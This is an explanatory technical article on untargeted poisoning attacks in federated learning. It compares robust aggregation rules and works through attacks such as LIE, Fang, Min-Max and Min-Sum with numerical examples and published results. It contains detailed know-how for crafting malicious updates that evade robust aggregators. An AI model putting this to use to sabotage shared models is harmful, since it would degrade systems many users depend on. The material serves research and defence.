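# Untargeted attacks on federated learning: what they assume, and what an attacker who cannot see other participants' updates can do

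## Federated learning and the ways to describe an attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method's name and standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and designed it with phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training material, but much of this data is private. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard (next-word prediction), Apple's Siri (speech recognition) and WeBank (credit risk) among the systems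 using the method.

The server cannot look at the clients' data, so it cannot check that a client trained honestly. A client that wants to ruin the model can send back any numbers. An attack is untargeted if it aims to make the model worse at its task in general. Much of the research on untargeted attacks assumes an attacker who sees every honest client's update or has a large dataset for the task, but a real attacker may not have either. How much weaker the attack is without them depends on how the training works and how the server combines the updates it receives.

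### One round of training

The server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current global model $w_t$, a vector of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Each selected client $k$ then runs ordinary training on its own $n_k$ examples. It measures the model's error on a small batch, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for one or more passes over its data. It returns either its trained model $w_{t+1}^k$ or its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server aggregates what it has received into $w_{t+1}$, and the next round starts.

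In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method when nobody expects an attack, the server takes a weighted average over the set $S_t$ of selected clients:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\; w_{t+1}^k$$

A client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. Adding the weighted average of the updates $\Delta_k$ to $w_t$ gives the same result. (In McMahan and colleagues' pseudo-code, the sum runs over all clients, selected or not. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the weights above, which add up to one.) The server cannot see the local datasets or their sizes, so it has to trust the $n_k$ that each client reports.

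McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either model alone. Every selected client therefore begins the round from the same global model, which the server sends to all of them, including the malicious ones.

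Huang and colleagues call the arrangement "on-premise decentralized learning", which can mislead. The data and training stay on the owners' premises or devices, but one central server usually coordinates the process by choosing the clients, sending out the model and aggregating the updates. Clients don't need to communicate with one another. Research on attacks by clients generally treats this server as honest. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) reason that whoever runs the server has no interest in damaging the model. They also assume that encryption protects all traffic between clients and server.

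Federated systems are broadly either cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device systems run on phones and similar hardware, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put them at anywhere from a few thousand to billions of clients. The server samples a small fraction of these each round, and some of those drop out when their connection fails. Cross-silo systems join organisations such as banks or hospitals, up to about a hundred according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. These clients have ample computing power and all take part in every round. Huang and colleagues use "cross-device" more loosely, for any system that anyone may join and that samples its clients. Their experiments sample ten of 100 clients each round, as a cross-device system would, but 100 clients is closer to the size of a cross-silo system.

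The data also usually differ from client to client, because one person's photos or one hospital's patients don't represent the whole population. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). They make honest updates differ from one another, so the server has more trouble detecting malicious updates by looking for unusual ones.

### What the attacker wants and where it interferes

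An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on inputs in general, so it can harm anyone who uses the model. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. The best-known kind is the backdoor, where the model works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign. A free-riding client tries to get the finished model without contributing data or computation, and sends back an update that only looks like the result of training. Its aim is not to damage the model.

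A small loss of accuracy can be enough for an untargeted attacker, such as a competitor of the operator. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of FEMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten characters on which a federated model reaches about 85% accuracy when it is not attacked. If an attack holds accuracy to between 78% and 82%, the operator may never find out, because it doesn't know that 85% was possible.

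Attacks also differ in where they enter the process. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples on a client, for instance by swapping their labels, and the client's software then computes an update from them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker sends an update of its own making. Model poisoning gives the attacker far more freedom, since some updates cannot arise from any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can produce a gradient of 50 for this function, but an attacker who writes the update directly can send 50. However, model poisoning requires control over the training software, while data poisoning requires only influence over what a device records. Some attacks combine the two by training on corrupted or invented examples and then adjusting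 the result before sending it.

Papers use the terms "Byzantine" and "model poisoning" differently. Distributed computing has long used "Byzantine" for a machine that may behave in any way, through fault or malice, and much of the work on robust aggregation keeps the word. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues reserve "Byzantine attack" for attempts to stop the model from converging, and use "model poisoning" for attempts to make it give wrong outputs for particular inputs. In most other papers, "model poisoning" means sending a crafted update for either purpose.

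### How the server combines the updates

The plain average gives way to a single malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in one line. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. If client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$, it sends

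$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the result is exactly $U$. The formula contains all the other clients' updates, so precise control of this kind needs an attacker who can see them (or estimate their sum). Crude damage does not.

Suppose ten equally weighted clients each send an update for a single parameter. Eight benign clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two malicious clients each send −20. The mean of all ten is −3.2, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, more than three times as far as the benign clients alone would have moved it. The attacker only had to guess the sign of the benign values. If it also knew that they sum to 8.0, it could set the mean exactly. For example, sending −9 from each malicious client would make the mean −1.

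Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit this. The two simplest treat each parameter separately, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. With ten values that is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, here 0.9 and 1.0, so the output is 0.95. The trimmed mean discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With $\beta = 0.2$ the server drops both values of −20 and the two highest values, 1.1 and 1.2, and the remaining six also average 0.95. The trim has to be wide enough to remove both values of −20, because with $\beta = 0.1$ one of them remains and the output is −1.65.

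Both rules still land at 0.95 instead of 1.0. They would land at 0.95 if the malicious clients had sent 0.8 in place of −20, so the extreme value gains the attacker nothing. What remains open to the attacker is a small push in every parameter, repeated every round, and the attacks that get past robust rules craft their updates to make the most of it. The theory has the same shape. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, Yin and colleagues show that no method can get the error in the learned parameters below roughly

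$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where, in their notation, $m$ is the number of clients, $n$ the number of examples on each and $\alpha$ the malicious fraction. They also show that the trimmed mean attains this rate. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Let $n$ now be the number of updates and $f$ the number of malicious ones the server wants to withstand. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score. The sum must include only near neighbours, because otherwise a group of malicious clients could shift the overall average by sending distant vectors, and one more malicious client could send that average and have its update selected.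 In the ten-client example with $f = 2$, an update of 1.0 scores 0.08 and an update of −20 scores about 2,188.

Keeping one update out of ten wastes the other clients' work, so Multi-Krum keeps several and averages them. Blanchard and colleagues run Krum, remove the update it selects, and repeat until they have $m$ updates, where $n - m > 2f + 2$. With ten clients and $f = 2$, $m$ can be at most three. Multi-Krum then keeps both values of 1.0 and either a 0.9 or a 1.1, which tie, so the output is about 0.97 or 1.03. Other papers, including *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark study of attacks and defences, define Multi-Krum as scoring the updates once and keeping the $m$ best. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the repeated version and left the one-pass version open. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) claims the first proof that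 Multi-Krum is robust at all, nine years after Krum, and notes that Multi-Krum is often preferred in practice.

Because the distance between updates is summed over millions of parameters, an update can be at an ordinary distance from its neighbours and still have a large error in one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to limit such errors, and they prove a bound on the attacker's leeway that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Bulyan's two stages. Repeated use of Krum first selects $n - 2f - 2$ updates. Then, for each parameter, the server averages the $n - 4f - 2$ selected values closest to their median. The guarantee requires $n \geq 4f + 3$. Ten clients with two malicious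 ones do not meet this condition, so the second stage would have no values to average. With an eleventh client sending 1.0, Bulyan would select five updates and average a single value, 1.0.

The table compares the rules. The third column takes the conditions that Zhang and colleagues list and applies them to ten clients. The last column gives accuracies that Shejwalkar and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients, non-IID data and no attack.

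| Rule | Output in the ten-client example | Most malicious clients tolerated among ten | CIFAR-10 accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 0 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | 4 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 4 | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.97 or 1.03 | 3 | 86.2% |
| Bulyan | not defined for $f = 2$ | 1 | 81.1% |

Krum itself reached only 46.9% in the same comparison, so a robust rule can cause a fair amount of the damage an attacker wants. "Tolerated" also needs qualifying, because Zhang and colleagues list equal-sized, IID client datasets as an assumption of all four robust rules, and real federated data rarely meet it. Krum's guarantee also requires the honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true gradient, which becomes harder to satisfy as training converges and the gradient shrinks.

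Random sampling also complicates the choice of $f$, which the server has to fix in advance. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, 20 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round. On average two of the ten are malicious, which is one more than Bulyan's guarantee allows, and about one round in three has three or more.

### Questions that define an attacker

Papers on poisoning open with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. A few questions account for most of the differences between threat models.

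Attackers differ in how much they know about the other clients' updates. An attacker with full knowledge sees the updates of all benign clients in the current round. One with partial knowledge has only the data and the honestly computed updates of the clients it controls. A global-model-only attacker sees only the successive global models that the server sends out. (Shejwalkar and colleagues use "full" and "partial" for knowledge of the clients' data, which is related but different.) Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker that knows everything, including the other clients' updates. This is the right assumption for proving robustness, since a rule that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones. But showing that an attack succeeds with full knowledge doesn't establish that an attacker without it would succeed.

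Attackers differ in whether they have data for the task. Data can partly make up for not seeing other participants' updates, because an attacker can train on realistic examples to produce something that resembles a benign update. Several well-known attacks can work from either data or other participants' updates but, as Huang and colleagues point out, need at least one of them. Data is harder to get for some tasks than for others. Records of patients with a rare disease, for example, are harder to get than photographs of pets.

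An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can tune an update to pass it. Otherwise, the attacker must guess a rule or craft an update inconspicuous enough to pass most rules. Data poisoners may not even know the global model, since corrupting what a phone records gives no access to the parameters being trained.

Attackers differ in how many clients they control and how they got them. An attacker can take over genuine participants, called compromised clients, which hold real data, or register invented ones, called fake clients, which hold none. The share of malicious clients probably affects results most. Many experiments assume 20% or more, while Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the share in production systems would be hundreds to thousands of times smaller.

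Finally, attackers differ in whether their malicious clients coordinate and whether they adapt as training goes on. The attack on the naive version of Krum needs at least two clients playing different parts. Huang and colleagues assume that one party computes everything and that all its clients may send the same update. Shejwalkar and colleagues call an attack offline if the attacker poisons its clients once, before training starts, and online if it crafts a new update in every round in which the server selects one of them. They note that the effect of an offline attack may fade quickly.

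### Measures of success

The papers measure damage in several ways, and the figures don't convert into one another without the underlying accuracies.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report attack impact, $A - A^*$, where $A$ is the accuracy without an attack and $A^*$ the accuracy under attack. The result is in percentage points. Huang and colleagues report a relative loss instead, which they call attack success rate:

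$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{acc - acc_m}{acc} \times 100\%$$

The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. One of the attacks that Huang and colleagues test against Multi-Krum reduces the accuracy of a model of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) from 82% to 52.6%, and that of a CIFAR-10 model from 50% to 24.6%. The clothing model loses more percentage points (29.4 against 25.4), but the CIFAR-10 model has the larger relative loss (50.8% against 35.9%). The relative loss also cannot reach 100% in practice, because a ruined model that guesses among ten equally common classes still gets about 10% right. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the maximum relative loss is therefore around 80%.

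In the formula above, $acc$ is the accuracy with neither an attack nor a defence, so any accuracy the model loses because of the robust rule itself counts as the attacker's success. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the median does poorly on non-IID CIFAR-10 data even without an attack. Both papers define accuracy under attack as the highest accuracy the model reaches during the run. A model that reaches 80% and then collapses would still count as 80% accurate, which understates the harm if the operator deploys the final version.

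An error rate is normally the share of test inputs that a model gets wrong, or 100% minus its accuracy. To judge the damage done by an attack that results in a 40% error rate, one also needs to know the error rate without the attack. Yin and colleagues use "statistical error rates" differently, to mean bounds on how far training ends up from the best possible model.

The defence pass rate measures stealth as the share of selected malicious clients whose updates survive the server's filter. It is defined only for rules that keep or reject whole updates, such as Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The median and the trimmed mean may use one entry of an update and ignore the next, so they don't accept or reject the update as a whole. A high pass rate doesn't imply much damage, because an update that barely differs from the honest ones will nearly always get through but achieve little. Conversely, Huang and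 colleagues find that one attack with a low pass rate does great harm the few times it gets through.

"Attack success rate" is the label most likely to cause confusion. Huang and colleagues use it to mean relative loss of accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues use it for targeted attacks, to mean the share of poisoned test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

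## Attacks computed from the benign updates

An attacker who sees the benign updates of a round can tell which way honest training is moving each parameter and how much the honest clients disagree. In the ten-client example, the eight benign values average 1.0, so honest training is increasing the parameter and the attacker should try to decrease it. The benign values run from 0.8 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A malicious value of 0.85 is within that range and would look like a benign one, unlike −20.

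An attacker gains nothing by sending extreme values to a robust aggregation rule, so the best-known attacks compute a false update from the benign ones and keep it within some limit. They differ mainly in how they set that limit. The attacks are easiest to understand if we assume the attacker can see the benign updates, though an attacker may well be unable to.

### A small shift in every parameter

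Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, noticed that earlier attacks and defences shared an assumption, namely that an attacker has to change at least some parameters by a lot. Their own attack (LIE, or ALIE in some papers) changes all of them by a little. For each parameter $j$, the attacker computes the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the benign values, and every malicious client sends

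$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

with the same $z$ for all parameters. A normal distribution is symmetric, so $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$ is just as inconspicuous, and in the ten-client example it is the harmful choice. With $z = 1$ the two malicious clients send 1.0 − 0.12 = 0.88. The mean of all ten values is then 0.976, a shift of −0.024. In general the plain mean moves by the malicious share times $z\sigma$, here 0.2 × 0.12.

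To choose $z$, Baruch and colleagues ask how far out the malicious value can lie and still be the median. Suppose $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious. A majority is $\lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor$ clients, so the attacker needs $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$ benign clients whose values lie even further out than its own. The largest $z$ at which it can expect that many is

$$z_{\max} = \max\Big\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n - m - s}{n - m} \Big\}$$

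where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

The formula has appeared in more than one form. The first version of the paper, from February 2019, has $(n-s)/n$ on the right-hand side, which counts the malicious clients among those that might lie further out, although only benign ones can. A reviewer quoted in NeurIPS's reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) wrote the bound with the benign clients alone, as above, and the formula that Zhang and colleagues give in their benchmark reduces to the same thing. The difference is not small:

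| Malicious clients out of 50 | Benign values needed further out ($s$) | $z_{\max}$, first version | $z_{\max}$, benign clients only | Resulting shift of the plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.05σ |
| 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 0.68σ |

(The last column uses the benign-only value.) With 24 malicious clients, the attacker needs only two of the 26 benign values to lie further out than its own value, and 24/26 = 0.923 corresponds to 1.43 standard deviations. With ten malicious clients, it needs 16 of 40, and 24/40 = 0.6 corresponds to 0.25 standard deviations. More extreme values would hardly help against the median. If the ten malicious clients sent minus a billion, the median would still be at about the 16th lowest benign value, roughly 0.25 standard deviations below the mean. For two malicious clients out of ten, the formula gives $z_{\max} = 0$, so the example's $z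 = 1$ already exceeds this.

Baruch and colleagues also used a larger $z$ than the benign-only formula gives. They split the training data among 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, for which that formula gives 0.36 and their own first version gives 0.60. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, they used $z = 1.5$, because they took 1.75 from the example with 24 malicious clients out of 50 and lowered it to leave some room for error. On CIFAR-10 they used $z = 1$ with 20% malicious clients. A value around 1 is easier to justify for Bulyan. Its first stage, as Baruch and colleagues describe it, keeps $n - 2m = 27$ updates, and if all 12 malicious ones are among them, the formula gives 1.11 for the second stage.

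The attack worked against every rule tested. The CIFAR-10 model, a network of about a million parameters, reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Under attack it lost 66% of that accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with the trimmed mean. (These must be relative losses, since the model had only 59.6 points to lose.) It lost only 28% with the plain average, so every robust rule did worse than no defence. Baruch and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the false updates among the benign ones, while Krum keeps a single update, which in this case was malicious. With Krum, the model lost 33% of its accuracy even when only 5% of the clients were malicious. An operator still can't safely go back to averaging, because a single client can easily ruin an average.

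It is unclear how much the attacker knew in these experiments. Baruch and colleagues say the attack doesn't need the other participants' data, because the malicious clients can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own. But another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that they didn't state whether the 12 malicious clients in the evaluation saw the benign updates, and asked how many clients make up the "representative portion" that the estimate requires.

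### A push against the honest direction

LIE uses the spread of the benign updates and ignores their direction. The formula adds $z\sigma_j$ to every parameter, including those that honest training is moving upwards anyway. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, built their attack around the direction instead. Let $s_j$ be +1 if parameter $j$ of the global model would rise this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker looks for false models $w_1', \dots, w_c'$ for its $c$ clients (out of $m$, in their notation) that solve

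$$\max_{w_1', \dots, w_c'} \; s^T (w - w'), \qquad w = \mathcal{A}(w_1, \dots, w_m), \quad w' = \mathcal{A}(w_1', \dots, w_c', w_{c+1}, \dots, w_m)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule, $w$ is the global model it would produce without the attack, and $w'$ is the model it produces under attack. The expression sums, over all parameters, how far the attack moves each one back from the value honest training would have given it. Because $\mathcal{A}$ appears in the problem, the solution differs from rule to rule.

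Fang and colleagues show that the best attack on the trimmed mean is for all malicious clients to send values below the lowest benign one where honest training raises a parameter, and above the highest where it lowers the parameter. Any such values work equally well in theory, so the attack keeps them close to the benign range to avoid looking suspicious. In the ten-client example (taking the parameter's current value as 0), it would draw them at random between 0.4 and 0.8, giving a trimmed mean of 0.95. Fang and colleagues use the same attack against the median.

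Krum requires something else, since it adopts one update whole. The attacker starts from the global model $w_{Re}$ that the server has just sent out and constructs

$$w_1' = w_{Re} - \lambda s$$

with the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects it. This is a step of size $\lambda$ in every parameter, in the opposite direction to honest training. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which count as close neighbours and so improve the false model's score.

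Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on non-IID data, and averaged the results over 50 runs. When the attacker saw everything, the error rate of a neural network on MNIST rose from 11% to 77% with Krum, from 6% to 23% with the trimmed mean and from 6% to 32% with the median. On tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer, the trimmed mean's error rose from 17% to 69%. Error was much lower on a small breast-cancer dataset with two classes, where no rule ended with an error rate above 18%. The server knew the number of malicious clients and set its rules accordingly, which favours the defence. However, each client took a single training step per round, on 32 examples for most of the datasets, and updates from so little data vary a lot, which favours the attacker.

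For comparison, they also tested what they call the Gaussian attack, in which each malicious value is drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to all clients' honest values. These values look like honest ones, and the attack changed the error rate on MNIST by no more than one percentage point under any of the three rules. Evidently, false values that blend in do little damage unless they are also biased in one direction.

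The attack depends on the aggregation rule, and researchers disagree about how well it works when the attacker doesn't know the rule. Fang and colleagues had their attacker assume a rule, and found that the resulting updates also worked against other rules, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, claim that the attack has no noticeable impact when the attacker doesn't know the rule.

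### As far as the benign distances allow

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr wanted attacks that don't need the rule but do more damage than LIE. Their false update has the form

$$g_{mal} = \bar g + \gamma\, p$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean of the benign updates $g_1, \dots, g_k$, $p$ is a fixed harmful direction, and $\gamma$ says how far to go. They try three directions: straight back against the mean update, a step of equal size against the sign of each parameter's mean, and the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. With the last of these, $\gamma$ plays the part of LIE's $z$. LIE fixes $z$ from the number of clients, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search for the largest $\gamma$ that the benign updates themselves leave room for.

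Min-Max keeps the false update no further from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert g_{mal} - g_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

In the ten-client example, the two benign values farthest apart are 0.8 and 1.2, which differ by 0.4. The false value must therefore lie within 0.4 of 1.2, so it can be no lower than 0.8. The two malicious clients send 0.8, which lowers the mean by 0.04 to 0.96. This shift is about 1.6 times LIE's.

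Min-Sum adds up squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert g_{mal} - g_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

The sum of squared distances from any point to the benign updates equals a constant plus $k$ times the point's squared distance from their mean, so the Min-Sum condition only requires the false update to be no further from the mean than the most remote benign update is. In the example, that distance is 0.2, so Min-Sum also sends 0.8. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter than Min-Max, with updates closer to the mean, but this is not always true. If seven clients sent 0.9 and one sent 1.7, Min-Max could go no lower than 0.9, but Min-Sum could go down to 0.3.

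| Attack in the ten-client example | Malicious value | Mean of all ten | Shift of the mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE, $z = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.976 | −0.024 | 0.963 | 0.95 |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fang, version for the trimmed mean | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.88 to 0.96 | −0.12 to −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Crude attack | −20 | −3.2 | −4.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

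All four attacks have the same effect against the median, but LIE is slightly weaker than the other three against the trimmed mean because 0.88 is not quite at the edge of the benign range.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also give versions for an attacker who knows the aggregation rule. The attacker searches for the $\gamma$ that moves the rule's output furthest from the benign mean. If the rule selects whole updates, the attacker instead searches for the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious updates are still selected.

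### Why small shifts do so much damage

A shift of 0.024 on an update of 1.0 slows the parameter down by about 2%, which would do little harm. The example understates the danger because its honest clients agree closely, with a standard deviation only an eighth of their mean. According to its published abstract, the attack in *A Little Is Enough* requires the variance between clients to be high enough. In training it often is, particularly towards the end, when the average update shrinks and the disagreement between clients doesn't shrink with it.

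Suppose the eight benign updates average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Under LIE with $z = 1$, the two malicious clients each send −0.9. The mean of all ten updates is (0.8 − 1.8)/10 = −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way, although the malicious value is only one standard deviation from the benign mean. As the parameter gets worse, the benign updates grow larger in the correct direction. If their standard deviation stays at 1.0, the mean of all ten reaches zero when the benign updates average 0.2. The parameter then stops moving, short of the value it would have reached without the attack.

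Repetition helps the attacker too. The average of eight honest values with a standard deviation of σ has a random error of about 0.35σ, so a malicious shift of 0.2σ is smaller than the ordinary noise in any one round. But the attacker can shift the average in the same direction every round, while the noise changes sign. If nothing counteracted the shift, it would add up to 20σ over a hundred rounds, while the random error would grow to only about 3.5σ. Fang and colleagues rely on the same accumulation for their attack. Zhang and colleagues class LIE among the attacks that coordinate across rounds, although *PoisonedFL* (2024) objects that all of these attacks make the malicious updates consistent only within a round.

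The number of parameters also affects whether distance can reveal a malicious update. Many honest values lie close to the mean when there is only one parameter, but no honest update does when there are a million. If each of the $d = 10^6$ parameters varies independently with standard deviation σ, every honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ = 1,000σ from the mean, and two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart. An attacker who shifts every parameter by σ from the mean sends an update at about the same distances, so distance alone does not distinguish it from an honest one. When the server averages the updates, the honest deviations largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions, but the malicious clients' deviations do not cancel one another because they all point the same way.

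The median and the trimmed mean prevent an attacker from shifting a single parameter by the full 1,000σ, but they do not prevent a modest shift in every parameter at once.

The Fang attack on Krum would fail in the ten-client example, because its false value has to be below zero and Krum would not choose such a value over eight that lie around 1.0. The attack can succeed in high dimension. Fang and colleagues use 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Let $R$ be the typical distance of a benign update from the benign mean. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. A benign update's nearest neighbours are other benign updates, each at a squared distance of about $2R^2$, so its score is about $156R^2$. The false update has 19 copies at distance zero and needs only 59 benign neighbours, so it gets a lower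 score if it is within about $1.28R$ of the benign mean. If the mean update is shorter than that, which easily happens when each client trains on 32 examples, the attacker can place the false update on the opposite side of the starting point from the benign mean and Krum will select it.

### How the attacks rank

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared all four attacks when 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and IID data, for an attacker who sees every benign update. The columns after the second show accuracy lost, in percentage points.

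| Rule | Accuracy without attack | LIE | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Their attack tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

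Min-Max or Min-Sum beats both LIE and Fang in every row, and knowing the aggregation rule adds between one and 13 points. The figures are averages of three runs, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute one anomaly of about four points to chance, so small gaps between columns are weak evidence of a real difference. Some of LIE's deficit may also come from the value of $z$, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set from the numbers of benign and malicious clients. For ten malicious clients out of 50, the benign-only formula gives 0.25, a quarter of what Baruch and colleagues used on the same benchmark. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also acknowledge that the Fang attack was effective on the non-IID data of its original paper, whereas the data here are IID.

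The order of the attacks changes on other datasets. On MNIST with the median, none of the four lowered accuracy by more than 3.6 points. On Purchase, a benchmark with 100 classes, LIE *raised* the accuracy of Krum by 15.8 points, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to the small added noise acting as a regulariser. On FEMNIST, where every client has its own handwriting, Min-Max lowered the accuracy of Multi-Krum by 79.5 points, from 86.6, but lowered that of Krum by only 0.1, compared with 18.3 for the Fang attack. The choice of harmful direction $p$ also makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10, their tailored attack on Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 36.8 points when $p$ followed the standard deviations and by 14.2 when $p$ pointed opposite to the mean.

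All the CIFAR-10 figures above are for training in which every client takes part in every round. When the server drew 10 of the 50 clients each round, Min-Max's damage to the trimmed mean fell from 41.6 points to 9.4, because in many rounds the server picked too few malicious clients to have much effect.

These attacks are still the standard test. *XFED* (2026) lists LIE, Fang, Min-Max and Min-Sum as the state of the art, but runs Fang against only four aggregation rules because the attack has no version for others. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests its defence against LIE (with $z$ fixed at 1.5), Min-Max and Min-Sum.

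The broadest comparison doesn't support a fixed ranking, however. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences, with every client taking part. On MNIST, LIE and Min-Sum were among the most damaging model-poisoning attacks. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging were the Fang attack and two much cruder ones, one sending random noise and the other sending the client's own update with its sign reversed. Neither of the crude attacks requires seeing the benign updates. (The noise is centred on zero with a variance that the attacker chooses, unlike Fang and colleagues' harmless Gaussian attack, which imitates the honest values.) Zhang and colleagues also report that Krum and the median deal well with such crude attacks, and that LIE is harder to detect but does less damage. So the value of seeing the benign updates depends a good deal on the defence, and an attacker can do without them if the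 server filters poorly.

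## Whether an attacker can see the benign updates

LIE, Min-Max and the Fang attack use the benign updates from the current round, or an estimate of them. In a simulation, the attacker can be given these updates because one program runs all the clients. In a real federation, the attacker would have to gain access to them, and Huang and colleagues doubt that it could.

The argument that an attacker can't see the benign updates has several premises. Clients send their updates only to the server, which is honest. The channels between clients and server are encrypted and authenticated, so nobody in between can read or alter an update. The clients of a cross-device system don't know one another, so an attacker can't tell whose devices to break into. It could find out by watching network traffic, but only internet providers and a few others can do that.

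Timing is also an obstacle, because the attacker has to read the benign updates before it sends its own in the same round. If it sends early, most of the other updates won't have arrived, and if it waits too long, the server may close the round without it. Updates it reads too late could still help it guess the next round's updates, though a cross-device server will have selected different clients by then.

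### Weak links and watched networks

The premise about encryption fails if the operator doesn't encrypt, or does it badly. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes clients sending their updates unencrypted, or all encrypting with the same secret key, which malicious clients would then also hold. It says separate keys may prevent this, but managing them for so many users could be difficult and costly. That seems too pessimistic. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, negotiates new keys for every connection, and large websites use it with millions of phones every day. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, says that TLS stops passive interception and that practical eavesdropping relies on unsecured Wi-Fi or inadequate encryption. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) also attributes eavesdropping to inadequate security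 on the client's side. Both papers therefore trace readable updates to faults in particular deployments rather than to federated learning itself.

Papers nevertheless go on assuming interception. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, define an attacker who intercepts what benign clients send to the server, and justify this as a common assumption in earlier work. It is common in papers, but that says little about real networks. (They also define attackers without this access, and their two basic attacks need only local information or very little global information.)

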